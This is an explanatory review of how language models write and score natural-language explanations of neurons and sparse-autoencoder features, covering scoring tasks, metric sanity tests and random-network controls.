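# Validity of automatically generated natural-language explanations of neural network behaviour

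## What automatic explanations are and how they are made

An automatic explanation of a neural network is a short, ordinary-language description of its inner workings, written by a language model. The network is usually a language model too, and most explanations cover one small component at a time. The public website Neuronpedia has pages for individual components. On the page for one component of Google's Gemma 2 27B, gemini-2.5-flash-lite's explanation is "Marvel comics and studios". OpenAI's o4-mini has described the same component as a detector of proper names from the Marvel franchise, such as film titles and characters. Either might be right, but there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) list this lack of ground truth as the first obstacle to checking such explanations, and they note that language models now do much of the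 checking as well as the writing.

Researchers want these explanations because a model's outputs do not always reveal what matters about how it works. When OpenAI released explanations for every neuron of an older model, GPT-2, it said that biased rules of thumb and deception might be hard to detect from outputs. An explanation used to find such problems must be true as well as plausible, and what would make it true depends on what it describes.

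### Neurons, features and the reason for automating

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Halfway through the model, it holds what the first half of the layers has computed about the text so far. The activation of any part of the network is the set of numbers it produces for a given input. A neuron is one of the smallest parts, and its activation is a single number per token.

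Many neurons have no single meaning, even though neurons seem like the natural thing to explain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Even a good writer could not describe that neuron well in one short sentence.

Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that they train on the activations of the model under study. An SAE learns a large stock of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each a list of numbers as long as the activation x, and rewrites x as a weighted sum:

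x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and every weight f is zero or positive. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the weights are zero for any one token. Each direction with its weight is a feature, and the weight is the feature's activation. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The features, and therefore any explanations of them, may leave out up to about a third of what the layer was doing.

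Ideally, each feature represents one concept, but training does not guarantee this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, points out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. Kim and colleagues describe a failure that cannot be detected by examining explanations one at a time. Two features may each activate on an arbitrary share of mathematical vocabulary, and "mathematics terms" will then look like a good explanation of either.

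Neurons and features each give one number per token, so the same methods work for both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the useful term "unit" for any part of a network whose activation is a single number.

There are too many units to inspect by hand. Kim and colleagues report that SAEs usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies with manual inspection typically cover around a hundred. At one minute per feature, inspecting an SAE of the larger size would take one person more than two years of full-time work and would cover only one place in one model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million features each at selected layers.

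### From fixed labels to free text

Early automated explanations came from computer vision and took their labels from a fixed list. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most labels marking exact regions. For each unit, they took the image locations with the strongest 0.5 percent of its activations and found the concept whose regions overlapped these locations best. If the overlap exceeded 4 percent of the combined area, they counted the unit as a detector of that concept. Each unit's label was therefore the best match on the list, which might not describe it well. For one unit, the method produced the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The researchers acknowledged that the method could not identify concepts missing from the collection.

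*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list of concepts with generated descriptions. Its procedure, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. The authors paid people to describe such image sets for about 20,000 units in seven vision models, with three people per unit, and trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. MILAN then searches for a description that is likely for the neuron's images but unlikely for neurons in general, which steers it away from phrases that would fit anything. One neuron in the paper activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone, and a list of single concepts has no entry for this combination. The authors acknowledged that the strongest images do not completely characterise what a neuron does in the wider network, a limitation that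 also applies to nearly all later work.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) extended automatic explanation to language models and used a general-purpose model, GPT-4, to write the explanations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, explained the neurons of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the method. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 explain each neuron from the 20 texts with the highest activations. GPT-4 then used the explanation, without seeing the true activations, to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text. In most of the work, the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

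OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in three hundred, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, a fairly early layer, even on a test that favoured texts with high activations. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. The neurons themselves were surely part of the problem, since many of them respond to unrelated topics.

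*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to SAE features. The team, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, released its software, which others now use as a standard tool. Explanations of features scored well above explanations of neurons. Which model wrote the explanations mattered less among the most capable models. Explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

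### One feature through the pipeline

To see how the steps fit together, suppose that researchers don't yet know what activates feature 4,127 of some SAE. The feature activates on numbers that state a measurement, strongly for oven temperatures, more weakly for doses, distances and weights, and not at all for dates and chapter numbers.

Researchers begin by running a large body of text through the model and recording every feature's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of mostly web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. For feature 4,127, the record might show 9.2 on the number in "preheat the oven to 350", 3.1 in "take no more than 40" and zero in "see chapter 12". The choice of text affects which features can be explained. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15 percent of the features in an average layer never activated on Paulo and colleagues' sample, so an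 explainer would have no examples of them to work from. On a sample closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1 percent.

The next step is to select examples. The simplest method is to sort the texts by activation and keep those with the highest values. For feature 4,127, these would all be recipes.

The explainer, the language model that writes the explanation, now receives the examples. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 of them, each 32 tokens long, with markers around the active tokens and the strength of each activation listed after the text. They asked it to describe concisely what the examples have in common. A feature that depends on something more than 32 tokens back will probably get a poor explanation, as they expected. Feature 4,127 gets the neat explanation "oven temperatures in recipes".

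If the researchers had drawn examples from the whole range of activations, the examples would have included doses and distances too, and the explainer might have written "numbers that state a measurement". But the examples might also have been too varied, and the explainer might have written only "numbers in various contexts". Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the strongest examples were specific but failed to cover the weaker activations, while explanations based on an even spread were sometimes too broad to be informative. Bills and colleagues had also noticed overly broad explanations in 2023.

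Last, a scorer makes predictions from the explanation without seeing the activations. The scorer is a language model or a person. In simulation, the task Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts the activation at each token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the unit, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the unit. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations, they scored each feature on 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 that did not.

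Suppose that only the strongest fifth of feature 4,127's activations come from recipes. Given the explanation "oven temperatures in recipes", a careful scorer identifies 20 of the 100 activating texts and correctly rejects all 100 inactive ones. Its accuracy is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. If the researchers had tested only on the strongest texts and a random selection of inactive ones, the same explanation would have scored 100 percent.

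Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing explanations for a million features would cost $200. Scoring usually costs more because the scorer has to read many texts for every explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features with the same software, including $45 for scoring.

A low score does not show which step failed. Kim and colleagues separate failures of the SAE, where the feature activates on inputs with no common pattern, from failures of the explainer, where a pattern exists but the explanation misses it. Feature 4,127 is an explainer failure. A better explanation was possible, but the examples were poorly chosen.

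### What an explanation can be about

An explanation such as "numbers that state a measurement" is only a noun phrase, so it can be read as more than one claim about the unit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two of these readings. In the first, the unit activates on all inputs that fit the description and no others. In the second, the unit causally mediates the concept, so changing the unit's activation changes what the model does with that concept.

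The pipeline above produces explanations that concern inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of such an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. It should let a reader tell which inputs produce a high activation, but it does not show what the activation is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" fits both.

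A claim about output describes how a unit affects the text the model generates. For feature 4,127, the claim might be that it makes words such as "degrees" and "milligrams" more likely to come next. Some units are easier to explain by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, though no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. An explainer that receives only activating texts has to work out why the model predicts such a word, which may be hard even when the effect is clear. Templeton and colleagues assessed the two kinds of claim separately in their study of individual features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They asked whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and whether intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour.

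An explanation can also cover a whole activation instead of a single unit. Such an explanation describes what the model's state contains at one point in a text. For example, at the token "40" in a medicine leaflet, the residual stream might contain the medicine's name, the expectation that a unit of measurement will follow, and the fact that the leaflet is written for patients. Some newer methods, such as the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), generate these descriptions directly from the activation.

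The most ambitious claims are about why a model behaved as it did, for example that it answered "40 milligrams" because it recognised the medicine and recalled the usual dose. Such claims need more evidence than any of those described above. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the example of sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, let researchers push the model's writing towards one or the other, or be part of how the model itself judges sentiment, and each of these can be true without the others.

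### Senses in which an explanation can be valid

In the weakest sense, an explanation is valid if it fits the examples that the explainer saw. The explanation "oven temperatures in recipes" fits all its examples but is wrong about four-fifths of the feature's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence for a description.

Showing that an explanation fits unseen data requires more evidence. The test texts must differ from those the explainer read, as Oikarinen and colleagues insist, and must include texts on which the unit is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate success on such a test as moderate evidence, and also ask for near misses and for proof that the description distinguishes the unit from similar ones. For feature 4,127, a near miss would be "chapter 12" or "in 1998", where a number appears but the feature stays inactive.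 Suppose the researchers rewrite the explanation as "numbers that state a measurement" and it passes all these tests on web text. It could still fail on other kinds of text, such as computer code, where the feature might also activate on version numbers, which are not measurements. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations from its own method might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

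Whether an explanation is causally true is a separate question, which more test texts of the same sort cannot settle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. Suppose someone claims that feature 4,127 makes the model write a unit of measurement. Researchers set the feature's activation to zero while the model continues "take no more than 40", and the model still writes "milligrams". This result does not affect the explanation of the feature's inputs, but it counts against the strong form of the claim about output, since the model evidently does not need the feature. The feature may still contribute. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that when a model has several routes to the same result, removing a feature that it really uses may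 change nothing.

An explanation is useful for prediction if someone who has it can predict the model's behaviour better than someone who does not. It can be useful in this way even if its causal claim is false. Anyone who sees that feature 4,127 is active can correctly predict that a unit of measurement will probably come next, even if switching the feature off would make no difference. A true explanation can also fail to help with a particular prediction. Suppose further experiments show that the feature has the claimed effect on output after all, and that the description of its inputs is perfect. A hospital wants to know whether the model will correct a patient who writes "400 milligrams" where the safe dose is 40. Both doses are measurements and both activate the feature, so the explanation does not help the hospital predict whether the model will correct the patient.

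## How explanations are scored

Most published scores measure how well an explanation fits texts that the explainer has not seen. A score depends on the explanation, but also on the scorer's capability and the researchers' choice of texts and formula. With some common choices, an explanation that is far too broad gets a perfect score.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the unit's maximum activation. For feature 4,127, with the explanation "numbers that state a measurement", a good scorer would predict 0 for each of the first four words of "preheat the oven to 350" and a number near 10 for the last.

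The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a₁, a₂, … and the predictions p₁, p₂, …:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all the tokens in the test. The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Scale does not matter, so a scorer that predicts half the true value everywhere still gets 1. False alarms lower the correlation, which drops to 0.61 over these five words if the scorer predicts 10 for "oven" as well as for "350".

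Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must make a prediction for every token. In the simplest version, the scorer writes out the numbers one after another. A shortcut is to put a placeholder after each token in the prompt, read the probability the scorer assigns there to each number from 0 to 10, and average the numbers weighted by those probabilities. Paulo and colleagues point out that the shortcut requires probabilities that the companies selling the most capable closed models do not provide.

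When activations are rare, a random sample of texts may contain hardly any activity to predict, as Atkinson and Feucht explain. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a "top-and-random" sample of the five texts with the highest activations and five random ones. This mixture makes scoring practical but distorts the score, and later work described the distortion precisely.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

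Paulo and colleagues argued that exact activations are mostly unnecessary for SAE features. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so knowing where a feature is active captures most of the variation. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

In detection, the scorer gets the explanation and five texts in random order, and answers with a list of five ones and zeros showing which texts fit the explanation. It does not have to find the token responsible. In fuzzing, it gets the explanation and five texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether every marked token in a text fits the explanation. For feature 4,127, a correct item would have "350" marked in the oven text, and a wrong one might have "the" marked. An early version of the task from EleutherAI had 50 texts with correct marks and 20 with marks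 on random inactive tokens.

With such unequal numbers, a scorer that approves every item is right 71 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items accepted + share of negative items rejected)

A scorer that accepts every item gets a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, the same as guessing. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative items, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Other researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) do in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The AUC is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher rating than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If the scorer can only answer yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

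The same explanation can score well on one task and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose explanation, beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked in a sentence about correct syntax, the scorer identified it as a linking verb. Without marks, it could not predict which of the many sentences with linking verbs would activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address were active. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one task.

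Purity measures how well a unit's activation predicts whether a text fits the explanation, rather than the reverse. The scorer labels ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 according to how well they fit, and the program then sorts the texts by the unit's activation, strongest first. At each fitting text, the program calculates the share of texts so far that fit. The score is the average of these shares, called the average precision. If the first, second and fourth texts fit and no others do, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. A high score means that almost all the texts with the strongest activations fit the explanation. Guessing gives roughly the proportion of fitting texts in the sample, which can be tiny, rather than 0.5. The measure comes from FADE, a framework that also uses newly written texts and interventions.

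Paulo and colleagues estimated what the other tasks cost in 2024, with 100 texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer:

| Task | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, shortcut | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

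With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, the cost ranged from $5,500 to $219,100. Purity should cost about as much per text as detection, because the scorer reads a text and returns a digit in both.

### A common form for all the scores

These procedures and most evaluations with human raters have the same structure, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe in a framework called NeuronEval. Researchers run a set of inputs through the network and record the unit's activation on each input in a vector a. For the same inputs, they compile a concept vector c, whose entries measure how far the explanation applies to each input, for example as the fraction of raters who say that it does. An evaluation is a function s(a, c) that turns the two vectors into one number.

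Evaluations differ in four respects. The first is the metric, s. The second is the source of the concept labels, which may be people, a language model, an existing labelled dataset or a generator that produces inputs to order. The third is what each entry of a and c stands for, which may be a whole input or a smaller piece such as a token or pixel. The fourth is the probing dataset, the collection of inputs on which researchers compare a and c. Network Dissection, for example, measured overlap between regions, using human labels, pixels as entries and a purpose-built image collection. Simulation measures correlation, using a language model's labels, tokens as entries and ordinary text. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier studies into the framework and found that many gave no reason for their choice of metric.

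The framework exposes a weakness in what may be the most common human evaluation. Researchers show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. Treat the unit's activity as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. A true positive (TP) is an input where the unit is active and the explanation applies. A false negative (FN) is one where the unit is active but the explanation does not apply, and a false positive (FP) is one where the explanation applies but the unit is inactive. Three standard metrics are:

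recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The share of top inputs that fit the explanation is TP / (TP + FN), which is recall and nothing else. False positives do not appear in the formula, and the raters never see an input that could be one. (Some papers call this quantity precision, because they treat the unit as the predictor and the concept as the truth.)

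Cost is a main reason for stopping there. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, calculate that labelling a full image dataset for one explanation, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. The labels would also be poor, especially for rare concepts, because their raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images showed lizards, a single rater with that error rate would correctly label 87 of them and wrongly label almost 1,300 other images as lizards.

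Their remedy is to show raters mainly images that have a high activation and that a cheap image model rates as probably containing the concept. They then correct for this biased selection by giving less weight to labels on images whose chance of selection was raised. This cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy about thirtyfold. A better way of combining several raters' answers cut it by another factor of five, and together the two changes reduced the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

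### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small invented case to show how metrics go wrong. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on pets and on nothing else, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). There are four candidate explanations:

| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
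| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Pet" is correct and scores 1 on every metric. "Animal" is too broad but also scores 1 on recall, because all three images that activate the neuron show animals. Raters who saw only those three would have no reason to reject it. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but score 1 on precision, because every image they cover activates the neuron. Both kinds of mistake lower IoU, so only "pet" scores 1 on it.

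EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision and low recall.

The invented case is unrealistic in that the neuron activates on half the images. Suppose someone adds 994 photographs of buildings. None of them activates the neuron, and none of the four explanations applies to them. For "animal", precision and IoU stay at 0.5, because neither formula uses images where the neuron is inactive and the explanation does not apply. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 0.998. The explanation now correctly excludes 994 of the 997 inactive images, though it still wrongly includes the same three as before.

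Detection scoring with randomly chosen inactive texts barely penalises explanations that are too broad. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation says it activates on "stop" in general. A hundred random inactive texts will seldom include "stop" without one of those words before it, so the error has almost no effect on the score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a particular context. They suggest using texts that activate similar features instead.

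### Two sanity tests for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two failures into tests that can be applied to any metric. Both tests start from a unit and the concept vector of its correct explanation. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. Any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a fall, and a metric passes if its score falls for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the tests.

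They ran the tests on real units from eight settings in vision and language. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept perfectly and are active on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives results for the real units and ten of the 18 metrics:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% |
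| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |

Only the first five metrics passed. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across every possible threshold for counting the concept as present.

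Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal unit that is active on a tenth of all inputs, doubling the labels lowers the AUC by 0.084. If the unit is active on one input in a thousand, the AUC falls by only 0.0008, because the false positives are a tiny share of the inactive inputs. IoU falls by half in both cases. Recall is an exception, because extra labels cannot lower it, however common or rare the concept is.

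The mean activation difference is the average activation where the concept applies minus the average where it does not. It favours explanations that are too narrow. Deleting half the concept's labels at random leaves the first average unchanged. The active inputs that lose their labels now count towards the second average, but it hardly rises because it covers so many inputs.

Top-and-random sampling can make an otherwise sound metric unsound. Half the test inputs come from the top of the activation range, where a broad explanation is right, and the few random ones rarely include an input where it is wrong. For an ideal unit active on 1 percent of inputs, extra labels lower the ordinary correlation by 0.15 but the top-and-random version by only 0.003. Oikarinen and colleagues think this accounts for an earlier finding in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that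 even those of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons with high simulation scores had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Oversampling top activations is harmless if researchers correct for it by weighting, as in the study with human raters.

An explanation that is too broad usually covers a neighbouring category rather than unrelated inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier using real subcategories and supercategories. The same five metrics came out above 90 percent. Balanced accuracy did better than with random labels, but its score still fell for only 65 percent of units when the explanation was too broad.

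By this standard, detection scores reported as balanced accuracy or AUC are weak evidence that an explanation is narrow enough, unless the inactive texts include near misses. Purity is stronger evidence. It corresponds to AUPRC with the roles of unit and concept exchanged, which Oikarinen and colleagues class as borderline. That version failed only for ideal units active on about half of all inputs, and SAE features are rarely that active.

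### What passing the tests leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both tests but almost completely lost its ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units. This change has no functional importance, because the next layer can absorb the constant. It did not affect correlation, which also came first in a separate comparison on units with known functions. In that comparison, a metric scored 1 if it ranked every correct explanation above every incorrect one. Correlation averaged 0.88, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Most of these units were in the final layer of a classifier, and hidden units may behave differently.

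Neither test checks whether a metric is sensitive to the strength of activations. IoU and the F1 score passed, although they only distinguish active from inactive. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built 80 artificial features and compared a correct explanation of each with one that confused strong and medium activations. Methods that use only yes-or-no judgments scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features. A method that predicts activations in steps, as simulation does, did so for 67. Their own method, DAME, in which the scorer ranks three texts by activation strength, did so for all 80. They designed the comparison around this one kind of error, so the result does not show how often real explanations make it. They also make a more general criticism of the 0-to-10 scale, that a single extreme activation sets the top and squeezes most of the others into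 the lowest steps, where real differences disappear.

Even with a good metric, scores can mislead if the test items are flawed or the corpus is unrepresentative. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, in the test items for 500 features, the activation peaks at the same position in the text in 91 percent of the activating examples. A rule could therefore use the position of the marks to answer the items without using the explanation.

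Finally, the tests apply only to claims about which inputs activate a unit. The vector a records when feature 4,127 is active, not what the model then does. Oikarinen and colleagues consider explanations of a unit's effect on output equally important, but leave them outside the framework. Bills and colleagues proposed a score that takes this effect into account. They replaced a neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions, and compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. The procedure required too much computation for routine use, so they mostly used correlation as a proxy.

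## Whether a high score is evidence for the explanation

A high score may reflect what a model has learned, but it may also reflect regularities in ordinary text or in how researchers built the test. Control experiments can distinguish these causes. Researchers can repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network or answer the test items without the explanation. If the score barely changes, it is weak evidence for the explanation.

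### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In one copy, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the network. They also used each model's saved state from before training.

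They needed a comparison in which explanations ought to fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise, giving the same word a different representation each time it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the random copies overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In the paper's random sample of individual features, the ten from layers 0 to 16 average 0.92 in the trained model, 0.83 in the random copy with trained embeddings and 0.51 in the noise control. Ten features are too few for a precise comparison, but the random copy's average is much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

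Random networks do not always score about as well as trained ones. Scores for random copies were relatively low in the smallest Pythia models, and Anthropic had earlier found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. SAEs also extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

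A random network can have explainable features because it preserves information about which token it received. Suppose an activation x is exactly the kind of sum that an SAE looks for, with directions d and mostly zero weights z. Multiplying x by any fixed matrix W, including a random one, gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

Only the directions have changed, so each new direction has the same weights as the one it replaced and is active on exactly the same occasions. An SAE can look for the new directions just as it would for the old ones. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, these steps did not destroy the sparse structure and may even have strengthened it, but the researchers leave open how much this contributes to their main result.

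The explanations of the random network may be correct. In layer 16 of a random copy, one feature activates on the word "record". Its explanation, that the token "record" often refers to a document, a collection of data or an achievement, scores 0.969. Anyone who reads it will know when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs.

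If so, a high score can still be evidence about when a feature activates, but it is poor evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Someone looking for signs of deception needs features that training produced, and an average score does not show whether an SAE has any.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average does not show. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate explanations. They measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens using entropy, which is zero when all the activation falls on one token. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random copies. The "record" feature has an entropy of 0.001, while a feature in the same layer of the trained model, which activates on numbers used as identifiers, has an entropy of 0.414 and still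 scores 0.957. In the random copies, explanations generally got worse as features responded to more tokens.

### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the features' directions. They worked mainly with the middle of Gemma 2 2B and tried three restrictions:

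- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and training may move each one only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- A frozen encoder has random weights, so that chance largely determines which texts activate each feature.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features per SAE and then judged which of 100 texts activated each feature. The widely quoted result is an average accuracy of 0.87 with random directions, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The 0.87 comes from the version with a soft-frozen decoder, and it undermines the scores less than it seems to. Training could still change the encoder in this version, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what an explanation of inputs describes.

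The restriction on the decoder is also looser than it seems, because a direction can be useful without matching a concept exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any random starting point. But if the concept's direction d is at right angles to the starting direction s, training can move the feature to 0.8s + 0.6d, which has a similarity of 0.8 with the starting point and 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

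The frozen encoder is the more relevant test for explanations of inputs, and there the scores did fall, with only about 30 percent of features scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for features with randomly chosen activation patterns, and Korznikov and colleagues rightly conclude that a good score does not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between it and them on each metric.

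In an experiment with artificial data, they built activations from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently used. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

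Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured the clarity of a feature separately from the quality of its explanation. In their intruder test, the scorer sees four short texts that activate a feature and one that does not, with some tokens marked in each, and must pick out the odd one without reading an explanation. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

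The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65 percent of the time. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did a little worse, but its accuracy on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84. If accuracy on a feature is high but its explanation scores badly, the explainer is probably at fault.

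In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four texts were among the strongest activating and the fifth was weakly activating, Llama 3.1 70B identified the fifth 51 percent of the time. Texts that activate a feature strongly therefore often look different from those that activate it weakly, and a single explanation may not fit both.

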